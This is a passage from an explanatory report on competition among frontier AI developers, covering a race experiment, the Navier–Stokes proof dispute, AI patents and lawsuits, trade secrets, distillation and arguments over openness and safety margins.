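None of these studies involves AI developers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports on a game in which online volunteers played companies developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people, who played in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development and could see the other's previous choice, progress and risk.

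| Player's choice | Points if the rival chooses Safe | Points if the rival chooses Unsafe | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 | 1 step |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 steps |

The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

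The main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as players facing 60%, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often.

They then looked for other patterns and found that players responded to their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were higher if the rival had just done so, about 1.8 times as high for players who had just chosen Safe and 2.7 times as high for those who had just chosen Unsafe. Some of this may reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks. When the analysis allowed each pair its own baseline, the estimate for players who had just chosen Safe fell by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance.

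The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but this was barely significant (p = 0.048). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate went the other way, with those ahead somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. In the simpler analysis without these distinctions, a player's position had no significant effect.

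The rules also gave trailing players a reason to take risks. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone too far behind to catch up could choose Unsafe, collect the extra points and lose nothing. A company that expects to fail anyway may think similarly. But in the game, unlike in Gan's model, an accident hurt only the player who caused it. Fernández Domingos and Han also kept the prize the same for everyone, so the experiment can't show whether a larger exclusive reward would make people less careful.

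### A race for credit: the Navier–Stokes dispute

AI developers have recently competed for a result that nobody can patent. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether solutions to them can "blow up", producing infinite speeds. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The Millennium Prize problems are among the most famous in mathematics, and solving one brings great prestige, even without an exclusive right to use the result.

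The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. According to *Why would you ruin your career?*, a September 2026 article in Live Science, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, but OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

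If Buckmaster is right, a rumour about a rival's approach was enough to make a frontier developer put thousands of agents on the problem. According to OpenAI, two teams arrived at similar ideas at nearly the same time, much like the firms behind patent twins. In both accounts, the developers competed hard without any prospect of a patent. The dispute also shows that when scientists use AI in their research, the company that supplies it may be competing with them.

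Buckmaster and Alpöge kept working after losing the race. On 20 November, they released a heavily AI-assisted proof that blowup can happen with no outside force, as Terence Tao described in a blog post that month. Both teams released proofs that a computer can check, so their speed did not leave readers unsure whether the mathematics was right. AI developers have no comparable way to check whether a new model is safe.

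### Which findings carry over to AI

Simultaneous invention probably happens in advanced AI development too, because it was most common in computing and frontier developers work on similar problems with similar methods. The 14% increase in follow-on work is harder to apply to AI because it comes from comparing two claims to one well-defined invention. A frontier model combines many methods, and a developer can lose the race for one and win the race for another. Its wins and losses might then cancel out, as they do for large patent-holding firms, but not if one milestone decided the whole contest, as in Gan's model.

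The finding that racing lowers quality does not depend on there being a single invention to race for. Structural biologists rushed even though a public database scored their work, and outsiders have a harder time judging how carefully an AI developer has tested a model. The harm from rushing would also be different, because another team can solve a protein structure again for $120,000 but can't undo a catastrophe caused by an AI model.

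Celera's contracts look more like AI companies' terms for selling access to their models than patents do, so the 20–30% loss of later research is a useful warning. If similar terms discouraged outsiders from studying AI models, some of the lost research would be about safety. But a gene has only one sequence, and researchers who wanted it had to accept Celera's terms or wait. A developer that can't use a rival's training method can often look for another, so exclusive rights over methods would probably block less.

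The structural genomics groups come closest to a test of what happens when being first matters less. They worked on the same kind of problem as other scientists but had different employers and a different mission, and the quality of their work held up better on the most sought-after proteins. This supports the idea that a smaller reward for being first leads to more careful work. Changing patent law would be a much less direct way to get the same result, because AI developers would still compete for customers, investment and prestige.

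## What patents do among frontier AI developers

The largest technology companies apply for hundreds of AI patents a year, while some frontier developers apply for almost none. According to Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026), Samsung filed 682 AI applications in the United States in 2025, Google 671 and Microsoft 585. OpenAI filed 27 applications there and Anthropic seven. The Chinese developer DeepSeek and xAI filed none for AI. If patents were a large part of the reward for reaching the frontier, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably file far more.

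### What developers own and what they have promised

PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) reviews all 69 of OpenAI's patent families, which are groups of filings that protect the same invention in different countries or forms. OpenAI filed 49 of the families itself, none before mid-2022. It acquired 16 more with the chip start-up Rain and four with the database company Rockset.

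Most of OpenAI's own patents protect features that a customer or competitor can see, such as editing text inside a document, generating video, or having an agent click around a screen. PatentVest goes too far in concluding that none of them cover a model's architecture, its basic training or the methods used to control its behaviour, because its own table includes six filings on training, scaling and safety. Another patent covers a way of training a model to use a computer. A small model learns from hand-labelled video which clicks and keystrokes caused each change on the screen. It then labels a huge amount of internet video, and a second model learns from that labelled video.

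OpenAI applied for its patent on the writing tool Canvas three days before launching it, and for its patents on the video generator Sora one day before announcing it. Filing before a launch keeps the launch from becoming prior art against the patent. In these cases, the launch date seems to have determined the filing date, and there is no sign that the patents affected when the products came out.

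Anthropic owns much less, about 17 patent families by PatentVest's count. It filed only about one of these itself, on an agent that uses a computer, and acquired nearly all the others, the oldest from IBM. Lumenci, a patent consultancy, counts 61 individual patents in eight jurisdictions, also mostly acquired. These figures are hard to compare with the seven applications Axios reported, since one family can contain several filings. The 18-month publication delay also makes every count of recent activity out of date.

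The most striking patent held by any of the three companies is Google's American patent on the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Google researchers described the design in a 2017 paper, and Google has held the patent since October 2019. OpenAI, Anthropic and many others have built their models on the design, but there is no report of Google suing any of them over the patent. The patent may be narrower than the general idea of a transformer, and a court might find it invalid, but Google has apparently never tested its scope or validity in court.

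Google and OpenAI have also made public promises about their patents. Calvin and Leung describe Google's older Open Patent Pledge, which lets other companies use a set of its patents if they commit not to sue Google over patents. OpenAI published its pledge in October 2024. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI promises to "only use our patents defensively". The promise doesn't apply to anyone who threatens or brings a claim against OpenAI, helps someone else do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users".

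The last exception could be very broad. A competitor that takes OpenAI's customers harms OpenAI in the ordinary sense, though a court might read the phrase more narrowly. Crouch (2024), in *The Substance of OpenAI's Patent Pledge?*, suggests that such ambiguities may make the pledge more of a public relations move than a real commitment. *OpenAI's patent pledge* adds that the pledge has no clear duration, which makes it hard for other companies to rely on. A developer planning a months-long training run, for example, could not be sure that OpenAI wouldn't withdraw the pledge partway through.

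Anthropic's clearest commitment is its membership in the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL), a new patent-licensing group whose founders also include IBM, Meta and Microsoft.

### Why companies collect patents they don't use

Defensive patenting means collecting patents mainly to deter lawsuits by threatening a countersuit. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind have said they patent machine-learning methods for this reason. Calvin and Leung quote Suzanne Michel, a Google patent lawyer, who in 2013 compared the situation to "mutually assured destruction". Michel said that a company could not opt out of building a massive portfolio because everyone else was building one.

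A simple calculation shows how the threat works. Let G be what a patent owner expects to gain from a suit, allowing for the chance of losing. Let C be its legal costs and L its expected loss if the defendant countersues. The owner gains from suing only if

G > C + L

L depends on how many useful patents the defendant has and on how much the patent owner sells, because damages usually depend on sales of the infringing product.

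Suppose, hypothetically, that G is $200 million, C is $30 million, and the owner has annual sales of $20 billion. If the defendant has a 20% chance of winning 5% of one year's sales in a countersuit, L is also $200 million. The owner can expect to lose $30 million by suing, so it doesn't sue.

Now suppose the owner sells the same patent to a non-practising entity, a company that makes no product and earns from licences and lawsuits. Critics often call such companies patent trolls. Because the company has no product that could infringe a patent, L is zero and the suit is worth $170 million, however many patents the defendant owns. Universities are in a similar position when they sue over their patents, though they do research of their own and people don't usually call them trolls.

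The deterrent is strongest between companies that sell many kinds of products. Calvin and Leung point out that if Google sued another large company over machine learning, the defendant could respond with patents on online shopping, drones, phones or self-driving cars. A developer with only one line of business has less to lose. In the example, an owner with sales of $1 billion would face an L of only $10 million and could expect to gain $160 million.

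Deterrence is therefore a poor explanation for why Google has not sued Anthropic, which has few patents it could use to countersue. Other reasons probably matter more. Google has invested in Anthropic and sells it computing power, just as Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Calvin and Leung note that some AI researchers see broad methods as mathematical truths and object to patents on them, so a company that enforced its patents aggressively might have trouble hiring. A company that sued would also risk losing its patent, since defendants almost always argue that the patent is invalid.

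Maintaining this balance is expensive. At 2020 rates, a large company paid $12,600 in US fees to keep one patent in force for its full term, and Calvin and Leung put Google's upkeep costs in the tens of millions of dollars. Patent disputes cost much more. In 2011, at the height of the smartphone disputes, Apple and Google each spent more on patent fights than on research and development. Google also paid $12 billion for the phone maker Motorola, which analysts thought it wanted mainly for the patents.

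Outsiders can't tell from a company's patents whether it plans to sue or to defend itself. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) reports that OpenAI paid for fast examination and received some patents nine or ten months after applying, giving up part of their term. The most obvious explanation, according to IPKat, is that OpenAI wanted to enforce the patents or use them in licensing negotiations. But a company also needs granted patents to countersue, since nobody can infringe an application. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) thought OpenAI might be preparing for suits from competitors and from companies that exist to assert patents. A portfolio would help only against the competitors.

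The difference between owning patents and enforcing them is crucial to the race. In Gan's model, a patent that everyone expects its owner not to enforce adds nothing to the winner's prize, except perhaps by protecting the owner's own sales from a countersuit.

### Suing over a method that nobody can see

A developer that wanted to assert a training patent would first need some evidence that a rival used the method, because American courts dismiss complaints that do not give plausible facts to support the accusation. The patent owner can demand the rival's internal documents and code only after its case gets past this stage. In the earlier example of data order, the rival's finished model would probably contain no clear trace of the order in which its training text was used. The owner might learn of it from a research paper or a former employee, but both sources become scarcer when developers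 are more secretive.

This helps explain why OpenAI mostly patents visible features, and complaints against AI developers also focus on what is visible. The University of Tennessee Research Foundation, a non-profit that licenses the university's inventions, sued Anthropic in July 2026 over patents on neural networks modelled on the brain. In *AI's intellectual property reckoning*, Hetzscholdt describes how the complaint matches the patents to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The foundation treats Claude Code's coordinator and worker agents as parts of the patented network, and messages about finished tasks as its synapses. It also uses Anthropic's documentation and training materials as evidence that customers infringe. All of this is public, but the match looks strained, and the foundation might have accused something else if it could have inspected the inside of the model.

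### When American law lets someone patent machine learning

Even a patent owner with good evidence may lose because the patent is invalid. The U.S. Supreme Court excludes abstract ideas from patent protection, and its ruling in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014) made this exclusion a serious obstacle for software patents. Alice owned patents on using a computer as a go-between to ensure that both sides of a financial deal would pay. Under the Court's test, a judge first asks whether a patent's claims, the passages that define what the owner controls, are directed to an abstract idea. If so, the judge asks whether they add an "inventive concept" that amounts to more than the idea itself. The Court ruled unanimously against Alice because using a generic computer to carry out an old business practice was not enough.

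Google, Amazon and Facebook had asked the Court to make abstract software patents harder to get, even though all three held many software patents. Calvin and Leung see no contradiction in this, because a company may want there to be fewer software patents and still need a portfolio under existing rules.

Calvin and Leung report that after *Alice*, examiners initially rejected over 90% of AI-related applications, often for being abstract. They compare this with an overall rejection rate of 48%. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because American examiners initially reject most applications in every field and many applicants succeed after changing their claims.

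In April 2025, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, applied the *Alice* test to machine learning in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox Corp.* Recentive had patented the use of machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which television programmes to show in which cities. Its claims involved training a model on past data and updating it as new data came in, which the court said is how machine learning works. The court held that applying a generic method to a new kind of data, without improving the method, is not patentable, even if a computer does the job faster than a person could.

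*Recentive* left room for patents on improvements to machine learning itself, and *Ex parte Desjardins* (September 2025) shows what such an improvement might look like. DeepMind had applied to patent a way of training one model on several tasks in sequence. A neural network that learns a second task tends to forget the first, so DeepMind's method estimates how much each of the model's internal values matters for the first task, then protects the important ones during later training. Judges at the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office had called this an abstract mathematical idea. A review panel that included the office's director, John Squires, disagreed and found that the method improved how the model itself worked. DeepMind still did not get its patent at that point, because the panel left in place a separate finding that the method was obvious.

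In August 2025 the Patent Office told examiners to reject a claim as ineligible only if they thought it was more likely than not ineligible. It made *Desjardins* binding on its own judges in November and added it to the examiners' manual in December. These steps make patents on training methods easier to get, but they do not bind the courts, which decide for themselves whether a patent is valid and still have to follow *Alice* and *Recentive*. Some members of Congress want to widen eligibility by statute.

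The company with the new data order would therefore have a reasonable case, because it would be claiming an improvement in training, as DeepMind did, rather than a new use of existing methods, as Recentive did. But its lawyers could not promise that the patent would survive a lawsuit. The current legal position may well increase the number of AI patents more than their value.

### Who is suing

The patent suits reported against OpenAI and Anthropic come from plaintiffs that do not build frontier models. The table lists the main AI-related suits of 2026.

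| Filed in 2026 | Plaintiff | Defendant | Federal court | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | University of Tennessee Research Foundation | Anthropic | Delaware | Neural networks inspired by neuroscience |
| August | Many Worlds 2T Innovations | OpenAI | Eastern Texas | Retrieval, personalisation and content generation |
| November | Flinn AI Technologies | OpenAI and Anthropic, in separate suits | Delaware | Attention, reasoning, retrieval, memory and agents |
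| Since May | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Microsoft (two suits) and Amazon (one) | Eastern Texas for the latest | A data-centre chip in the latest |

*OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (Quinn, 2026) reports that Many Worlds sued OpenAI on 31 August over five patents. OpenAI will probably argue that the patents cover abstract ideas, which would test how much *Recentive* protects AI developers. Retrieval and personalisation are long-standing uses of computers, so Many Worlds will need to show that its patents improve the technology.

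Flinn's suits target the models' inner workings more directly. *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) contains a ChatGPT-written summary of the complaints, so its details deserve some caution. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* confirms that a Texas company sued Anthropic over patents on attention, the operation a transformer uses to weigh different parts of its input against each other. According to the summary, Flinn filed both suits on 12 November over the same five patents. The Patent Office issued them all in 2025, but the applications go back to August 2015 and January 2016, before Google's researchers published the transformer.

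The five patents contain 1,080 claims, though Flinn has so far accused the companies of infringing only a few. Flinn relies on public facts, for example that both companies acknowledge using transformers and sell models that reason at length before answering. A court would have to decide whether the models' internal operations match the claims and whether the claims were new in 2015. Researchers had already published a form of attention for machine translation in 2014, so the defendants could start by arguing that the claims were not new.

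If Flinn won on its broadest claims, every company that uses transformers could owe it money, but that is unlikely. The suits are at the earliest stage, and no court has decided whether the patents are valid or whether anyone infringed them.

MIT's suits have less to do with AI models. *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?* (Robert, 2026) reports that the latest one accuses Microsoft of infringing one patent with its Adams Bridge Accelerator, an open-source chip design for data centres. Adams Bridge speeds up encryption, which benefits AI companies among other customers. Lawyers quoted by Robert still expect more suits over AI and data centres, because owners of hardware patents also sued after the internet, Wi-Fi and smartphones spread.

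Chip patents could matter more to the race than software patents, since every developer depends on a few suppliers. Mondaq's *NVIDIA AI chips targeted in new West Texas complaint* describes a suit by Neural AI, a company formed in Texas in July 2024. Neural AI obtained patents that date back to 2006 and originated at the start-up Neurala, whose inventors say they discussed their technology with Nvidia in 2007. An order against Nvidia's chips would affect almost everyone who trains models, but it would affect Google less because Google also designs its own chips.

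Earlier suits have had little visible effect. MITII, a company unconnected to MIT, sued OpenAI in Northern California over four patents and named the Sora app. PatSnap's *MITII v. OpenAI* records that the court dismissed the case after 119 days and that MITII cannot bring the same claims again. According to Brittain's Reuters report, the Tennessee suit is "thought to be" the first patent case against Anthropic. But GreyB's *Yonce v. Openai, LP* lists Anthropic as a party to a Delaware patent case from October 2025, along with OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. GreyB lists no patents or lawyers for that case, so it may not have been much of a threat.

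### Three predictions from 2020

In a paper written nearly three years before the release of ChatGPT, Calvin and Leung described three ways AI companies' use of intellectual property might develop. They said these were illustrations and might overlap.

In their first scenario, **open research continues**. Large developers keep patenting defensively but don't sue, and competition for researchers keeps them publishing. Patent trolls bring some suits, but these remain fairly insignificant. The prediction about patents has held up well. No frontier developer is reported to have sued another over patents, and no troll is reported to have won a case that changed how the industry works. The prediction about openness has been much less accurate. OpenAI published its early work on scaling and on training with human feedback, but PatentVest describes it as keeping some of its later science as a trade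 secret.

The second scenario was **patent lawsuits and secrecy**. One large company sues, others retaliate, and developers stop publishing so that rivals cannot patent the next step first or use a paper as evidence of infringement. Calvin and Leung named IBM as a candidate to sue first because it had many AI patents and a struggling core business. They also worried about university researchers, who have no general exemption from patent suits in the United States.

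Only half of this scenario has happened. Developers became more secretive, but there was no patent war, so fear of patent suits can't be the main reason for the secrecy. IBM helped found a licensing group instead of suing its rivals. Universities have sued, with MIT and the Tennessee foundation bringing four of the suits in the table.

The third scenario, an **expansion of patent pools**, has recently begun. In a patent pool, several owners license their patents together on common terms. Calvin and Leung's example is a group of eight companies that licensed DVD technology, so that a manufacturer could get all the permissions it needed in one place. They thought patent pools might suit AI if a few companies came to dominate it. They also hoped that a pool could impose ethical conditions on its users.

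SAIL is the closest thing to such a pool so far. Its founders are IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and the drug company Genentech, and the companies involved have filed or acquired more than 33,000 patents (ip fray, *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first ever patent licensing group*). OpenAI and Google are not among the founders. The agreement covers only some of the members' patents. MLex estimates that about 41% of Anthropic's would qualify, the largest share of any current member. That is about 25 patents by Lumenci's count, so Anthropic contributes very little compared with Microsoft or IBM and may gain considerable legal protection.

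The founders want fewer legal disputes and faster development, according to MLex's *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*. As the title suggests, a pool could intensify competition by removing a possible obstacle. The effect is probably small, because there were no reports of members blocking each other's AI models before they joined. SAIL also cannot protect its members from Flinn or Many Worlds, because a pool has no power over patent owners outside it.

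### Whether a patent has ever changed a frontier model

There is no documented case in which a patent made a developer release a frontier model earlier, release it later or build it differently.

There is fairly good evidence that patents are not an important motive for frontier AI developers. OpenAI filed no patents of its own before mid-2022, when it had already released GPT-3, the large language model that preceded ChatGPT. Anthropic had filed only about one patent family itself when it reached the frontier. Google invented and patented the transformer but did not stop other companies from building their businesses on it. Investors and founders may have hoped that patents would become valuable later, but they have not acted as if this mattered much.

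Delays and changes of direction are harder to rule out, because a developer that avoided a method on its lawyers' advice would have no reason to announce it. Thompson and Kuhn could find signs of inventing around patents because the losers in the patent races they studied later filed patents of their own. Developers who keep their methods secret leave no such evidence. Still, a patent that had stopped a major model would probably have led to a lawsuit or a public complaint, and no such case is known.

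American law also makes it unlikely that the current suits will stop anyone. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent owner who wins in court does not automatically get an order to stop the infringement. Such orders are especially hard to get for owners without a competing product, because money can usually make up for their loss. Frontier developers can afford large payments. On the day the Tennessee foundation sued, a judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with copyright owners, Brittain reports.

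A successful plaintiff of this kind would affect the race much as a tax would. If every developer had to pay the same percentage of its sales, Gan's prize share would stay the same. A fixed fee would be harder on small developers and might push some of them out of the race.

A patent owned by one of the leading developers could hinder competitors more, because that company would rather keep its rivals out of the market than collect royalties from them. The leading developers' present restraint depends on their having products to lose, money invested in each other and reputations to keep. A failing developer would have less of all three, and could sue its former rivals or sell its patents to someone who would. OpenAI's pledge, for example, might not bind a buyer.

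## How secrecy, copying and publication set the length of a lead

Since frontier developers rarely enforce patents, a developer's lead lasts until its rivals copy its methods or work them out themselves. Trade secret law, contracts and employment law can prevent some copying, but they work much better against people who take files than against people who remember what they learned.

### How a finding leaves a laboratory

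In the earlier example, a company's new data order cuts the computing needed for training by a fifth. Its rivals might learn the method from a published paper. An employment contract normally makes such a finding the company's property and lets the company decide whether its researchers may publish it. Once a paper is out, the company can't make the method a trade secret again. Companies have accepted this loss partly to attract staff. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, points out that the most capable young researchers gain the most from showing their abilities. The originator of a published idea still has a short head start, because copying it takes time and effort.

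When Bostrom wrote this, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Frontier developers now treat even the speed of their progress as sensitive. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own record and noted that developers rarely share such data. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said developers usually keep secret how much computing power they use for training, for competitive reasons, and accepted that disclosing Anthropic's figures would hurt the company competitively.

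Loss curves and computing totals could help a rival even though they don't explain how to train a better model. The rival's researchers would learn what result is possible with a given amount of computing, and that a better method than theirs must exist.

A developer can also release a finished model for anyone to download. The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are then no longer secret, but the developer can still keep its training method secret. A licence may restrict what people do with the model, though the developer would have to find violations and sue over them. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also published a paper on the training method and expressly allowed others to train their own models on R1's outputs. Rivals could therefore learn from R1 without breaking any promise or taking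 anything in secret.

Engineers who change jobs must keep their old employer's secrets, but in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, the employer generally can't stop them from joining a competitor. State law voids nearly all non-compete clauses, and California courts won't block a move just because the engineer would inevitably draw on those secrets in the new job. Some other places enforce non-competes for a limited time, so an employer there could keep an engineer away from rivals for months.

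Holding the new employer responsible is hard, as Elon Musk's company xAI found. In September 2025 it sued OpenAI, claiming that former xAI employees had taken confidential information, including source code related to the chatbot Grok, to their new jobs there. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026), Judge Rita Lin dismissed one version of the suit in February 2026 and the revised version in June. Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer Xuechen Li to misappropriate secrets, or that Li disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. She made the dismissal final because she thought it would be "futile" for xAI to continue.

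xAI did not plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Like the owner of a patent on a training method, a company in xAI's position can't see inside a rival's laboratory. An engineer who takes files may still be personally liable. But a developer that tells its recruits to bring nothing with them can lawfully benefit from their skill and experience, which may be the main reason it hired them.

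A recent appeal from another industry could make these cases even harder. In July 2026, the federal appeals court that covers California overturned Comet Technologies' $40 million verdict against XP Power. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*, the trial court had wrongly told the jury that XP Power had to prove that the claimed secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered. If the owner must instead prove that its secrets could not have been obtained in these ways, AI developers may struggle to do so, because their rivals often pursue similar ideas.

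Outright theft is a crime. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Ding had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with two companies in China. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison, which may well deter employees but is less of a threat to hackers whom the United States can't arrest. The case was also slow compared with the leads at stake in AI. Ding began copying files in 2022, so anyone who received them would have had years to use them before the verdict.

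Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. It does not require access to the laboratory, because the developer sells the outputs. Frontier developers' terms of service generally forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, so a customer who does this breaks a contract. A trade secret claim is less certain, because reverse engineering is lawful. However, American federal law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, so a developer would have a better case against someone who opened accounts under false names.

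In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It said when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Detecting and closing accounts is probably a better defence against companies in another country than suing for breach of contract.

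Distillation passes on a model's abilities but not the methods that produced them. A rival that distilled the company's model would not learn the data order and would need another way to improve on the original. Distillation should therefore shorten a lead in products more than a lead in research. In a paper about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that distillation and evasion of export controls have let Chinese developers stay close behind the frontier. It thinks stopping both might lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The estimate does not separate the effects of distillation and export-control evasion, and Anthropic would benefit commercially if the government acted on it.

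### Why secrets matter more when progress comes from algorithms

Only one company at a time can use a given chip, but any number can use a method once they know it. A company that is ahead because of its methods could therefore lose its whole lead through leaks, while one that is ahead because it has more chips loses only part of its advantage when a method leaks.

Better methods probably now account for much of the progress in AI. Kaplan writes that improvements in algorithms have dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. *My picture of the present in AI* offers a guess that algorithms account for 60 or 80% of overall progress. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the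 most important resource" for AI research, because finding better algorithms requires it.

A simple formula gives an idea of what secrecy is worth. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of g each year, a rival whose methods are m months out of date needs

g^(m/12)

times as much computing as the leader. Barnett (2025) cites an estimate that g is about 3. A rival six months behind would then need 1.7 times as much computing, and a rival one year behind would need three times as much. If g were 6, the same delays would multiply the bill by 2.4 and 6.

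By the same formula, a single secret gives only a short lead. A rival that doesn't know the data order needs 1.25 times as much computing. Ordinary progress closes that gap in about two and a half months at g = 3, and in about six and a half weeks at g = 6. A developer that depends on secrecy therefore needs a steady supply of new secrets, and has more to fear from losing a whole team, or from a spy who stays for years, than from a single leaked method.

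Leaks also save a rival the cost of finding out what works. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

In this model, a company with the same researchers as the leader but half the computing power for experiments progresses at 73% of the leader's speed. If the company learns which experiments succeeded, it can skip the rest, so leaks especially help developers short of computing power for research.

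But the same developers may not get much use out of what they learn. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements have little effect or even do some harm in small training runs and become valuable only in large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a method makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A small company that copied such a method would gain little, so leaks of this kind would mainly help the leader's closest and best-equipped rivals.

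### Gan's argument for complete publication

A leader wants to keep its secrets, but the effect on safety of losing them is disputed. Gan argues that publication would slow the race if it were complete and without delay. In this ideal case, which Gan calls open source, every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, and all of them work from the same frontier.

When developers publish their research, a discovery by one brings forward everyone's arrival date by the same amount, so nobody gets ahead. Each of the N developers then has a 1/N chance of winning the prize, however much research it does. In the baseline, this lowers the hurdle for a month's delay from about 8.3% to 0.75%.

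Publication also makes each developer take full account of the danger it causes. With separate frontiers, a developer that slows down alone bears the whole delay but removes only one Nth of the danger. With a shared frontier, its research is one Nth of the common effort, so if it slows down alone, the delay to everyone's arrival and the reduction in danger are both one Nth of what they would be if all developers slowed down. The hurdle therefore falls to the discount rate, 0.25%, as it does under a common rule.

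The payoffs show the same thing. Let z be the average share of computing that developers put into research. Each developer's expected payoff is

e^(−H(z)) × e^(−rT(z)) × (Π/N + B)

where H(z) is the total hazard and T(z) is the arrival date. The last factor is constant, so all the developers want the same z, and it is also the best one for the industry as a whole. Removing the contest but keeping separate frontiers would give a research share of 0.33% and a takeoff period of 55 months. Complete publication lowers the share to 0.06%, as a common rule would.

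Gan's result determines only the developers' average share, so one of the three could do all the research, with a share of 0.18%. This is harmless in the model because research has no separate cost for the developer doing it. If it did, each developer would want the others to do the research.

Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short of this ideal. Developers may publish late, which gives them a head start until they do and brings back part of the contest. If publishing late let a developer arrive six months early, its odds against each rival would be 1.57 to 1, and its chance of winning against two evenly matched rivals would rise from 33% to 44%. Developers may also do some research privately, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Finally, published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Publishing only to domestic developers would require some limit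 on foreign access.

Publication would have to be enforced, because a developer that withheld one important finding while the others published theirs would benefit from their work and still get ahead. Abolishing trade secret law would not prevent this, because companies could still keep findings secret with passwords, locked rooms and small teams.

### Bostrom's argument that openness leaves less room to pause

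Bostrom expects openness to make the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, developers will differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them will be able to build systems near the state of the art. He worries most about the last stage before the first superintelligent system.

Suppose a developer can do some of the work needed to control an advanced AI system only after building the rest of the system, and this work takes six months. A developer with a one-year lead can stop, do the work and still be ahead. If its lead is two months, a less careful rival may overtake it during the pause. With enough competitors near the frontier, at least one would probably be willing to go ahead without the safeguards, and a large group would find it harder to agree to stop.

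A lead also lets a developer accept a safe system that performs worse. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead could use the slow version until it found a better way to control the fast one. In a close race, a developer that chose the slow version could lose first place.

Openness has advantages that limit Bostrom's case against it. It makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, reduces duplicated research, and gives more people access to existing technology. Bostrom favours openness about safety methods and developers' goals, and letting outsiders help with safety work. Openness could either speed up or slow down AI development. Researchers would learn from each other faster, but a general rule against secrecy or patents would make ideas less profitable, so companies might invest less.

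The argument for a long lead also depends on who has it. A lead gives a developer the option of pausing, but a careless developer may use the time to get further ahead. Secrecy would then make it harder for more careful rivals to catch up.

### A model in which teams trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, examine a race in which developers can get ahead by being less careful. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is

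c − s

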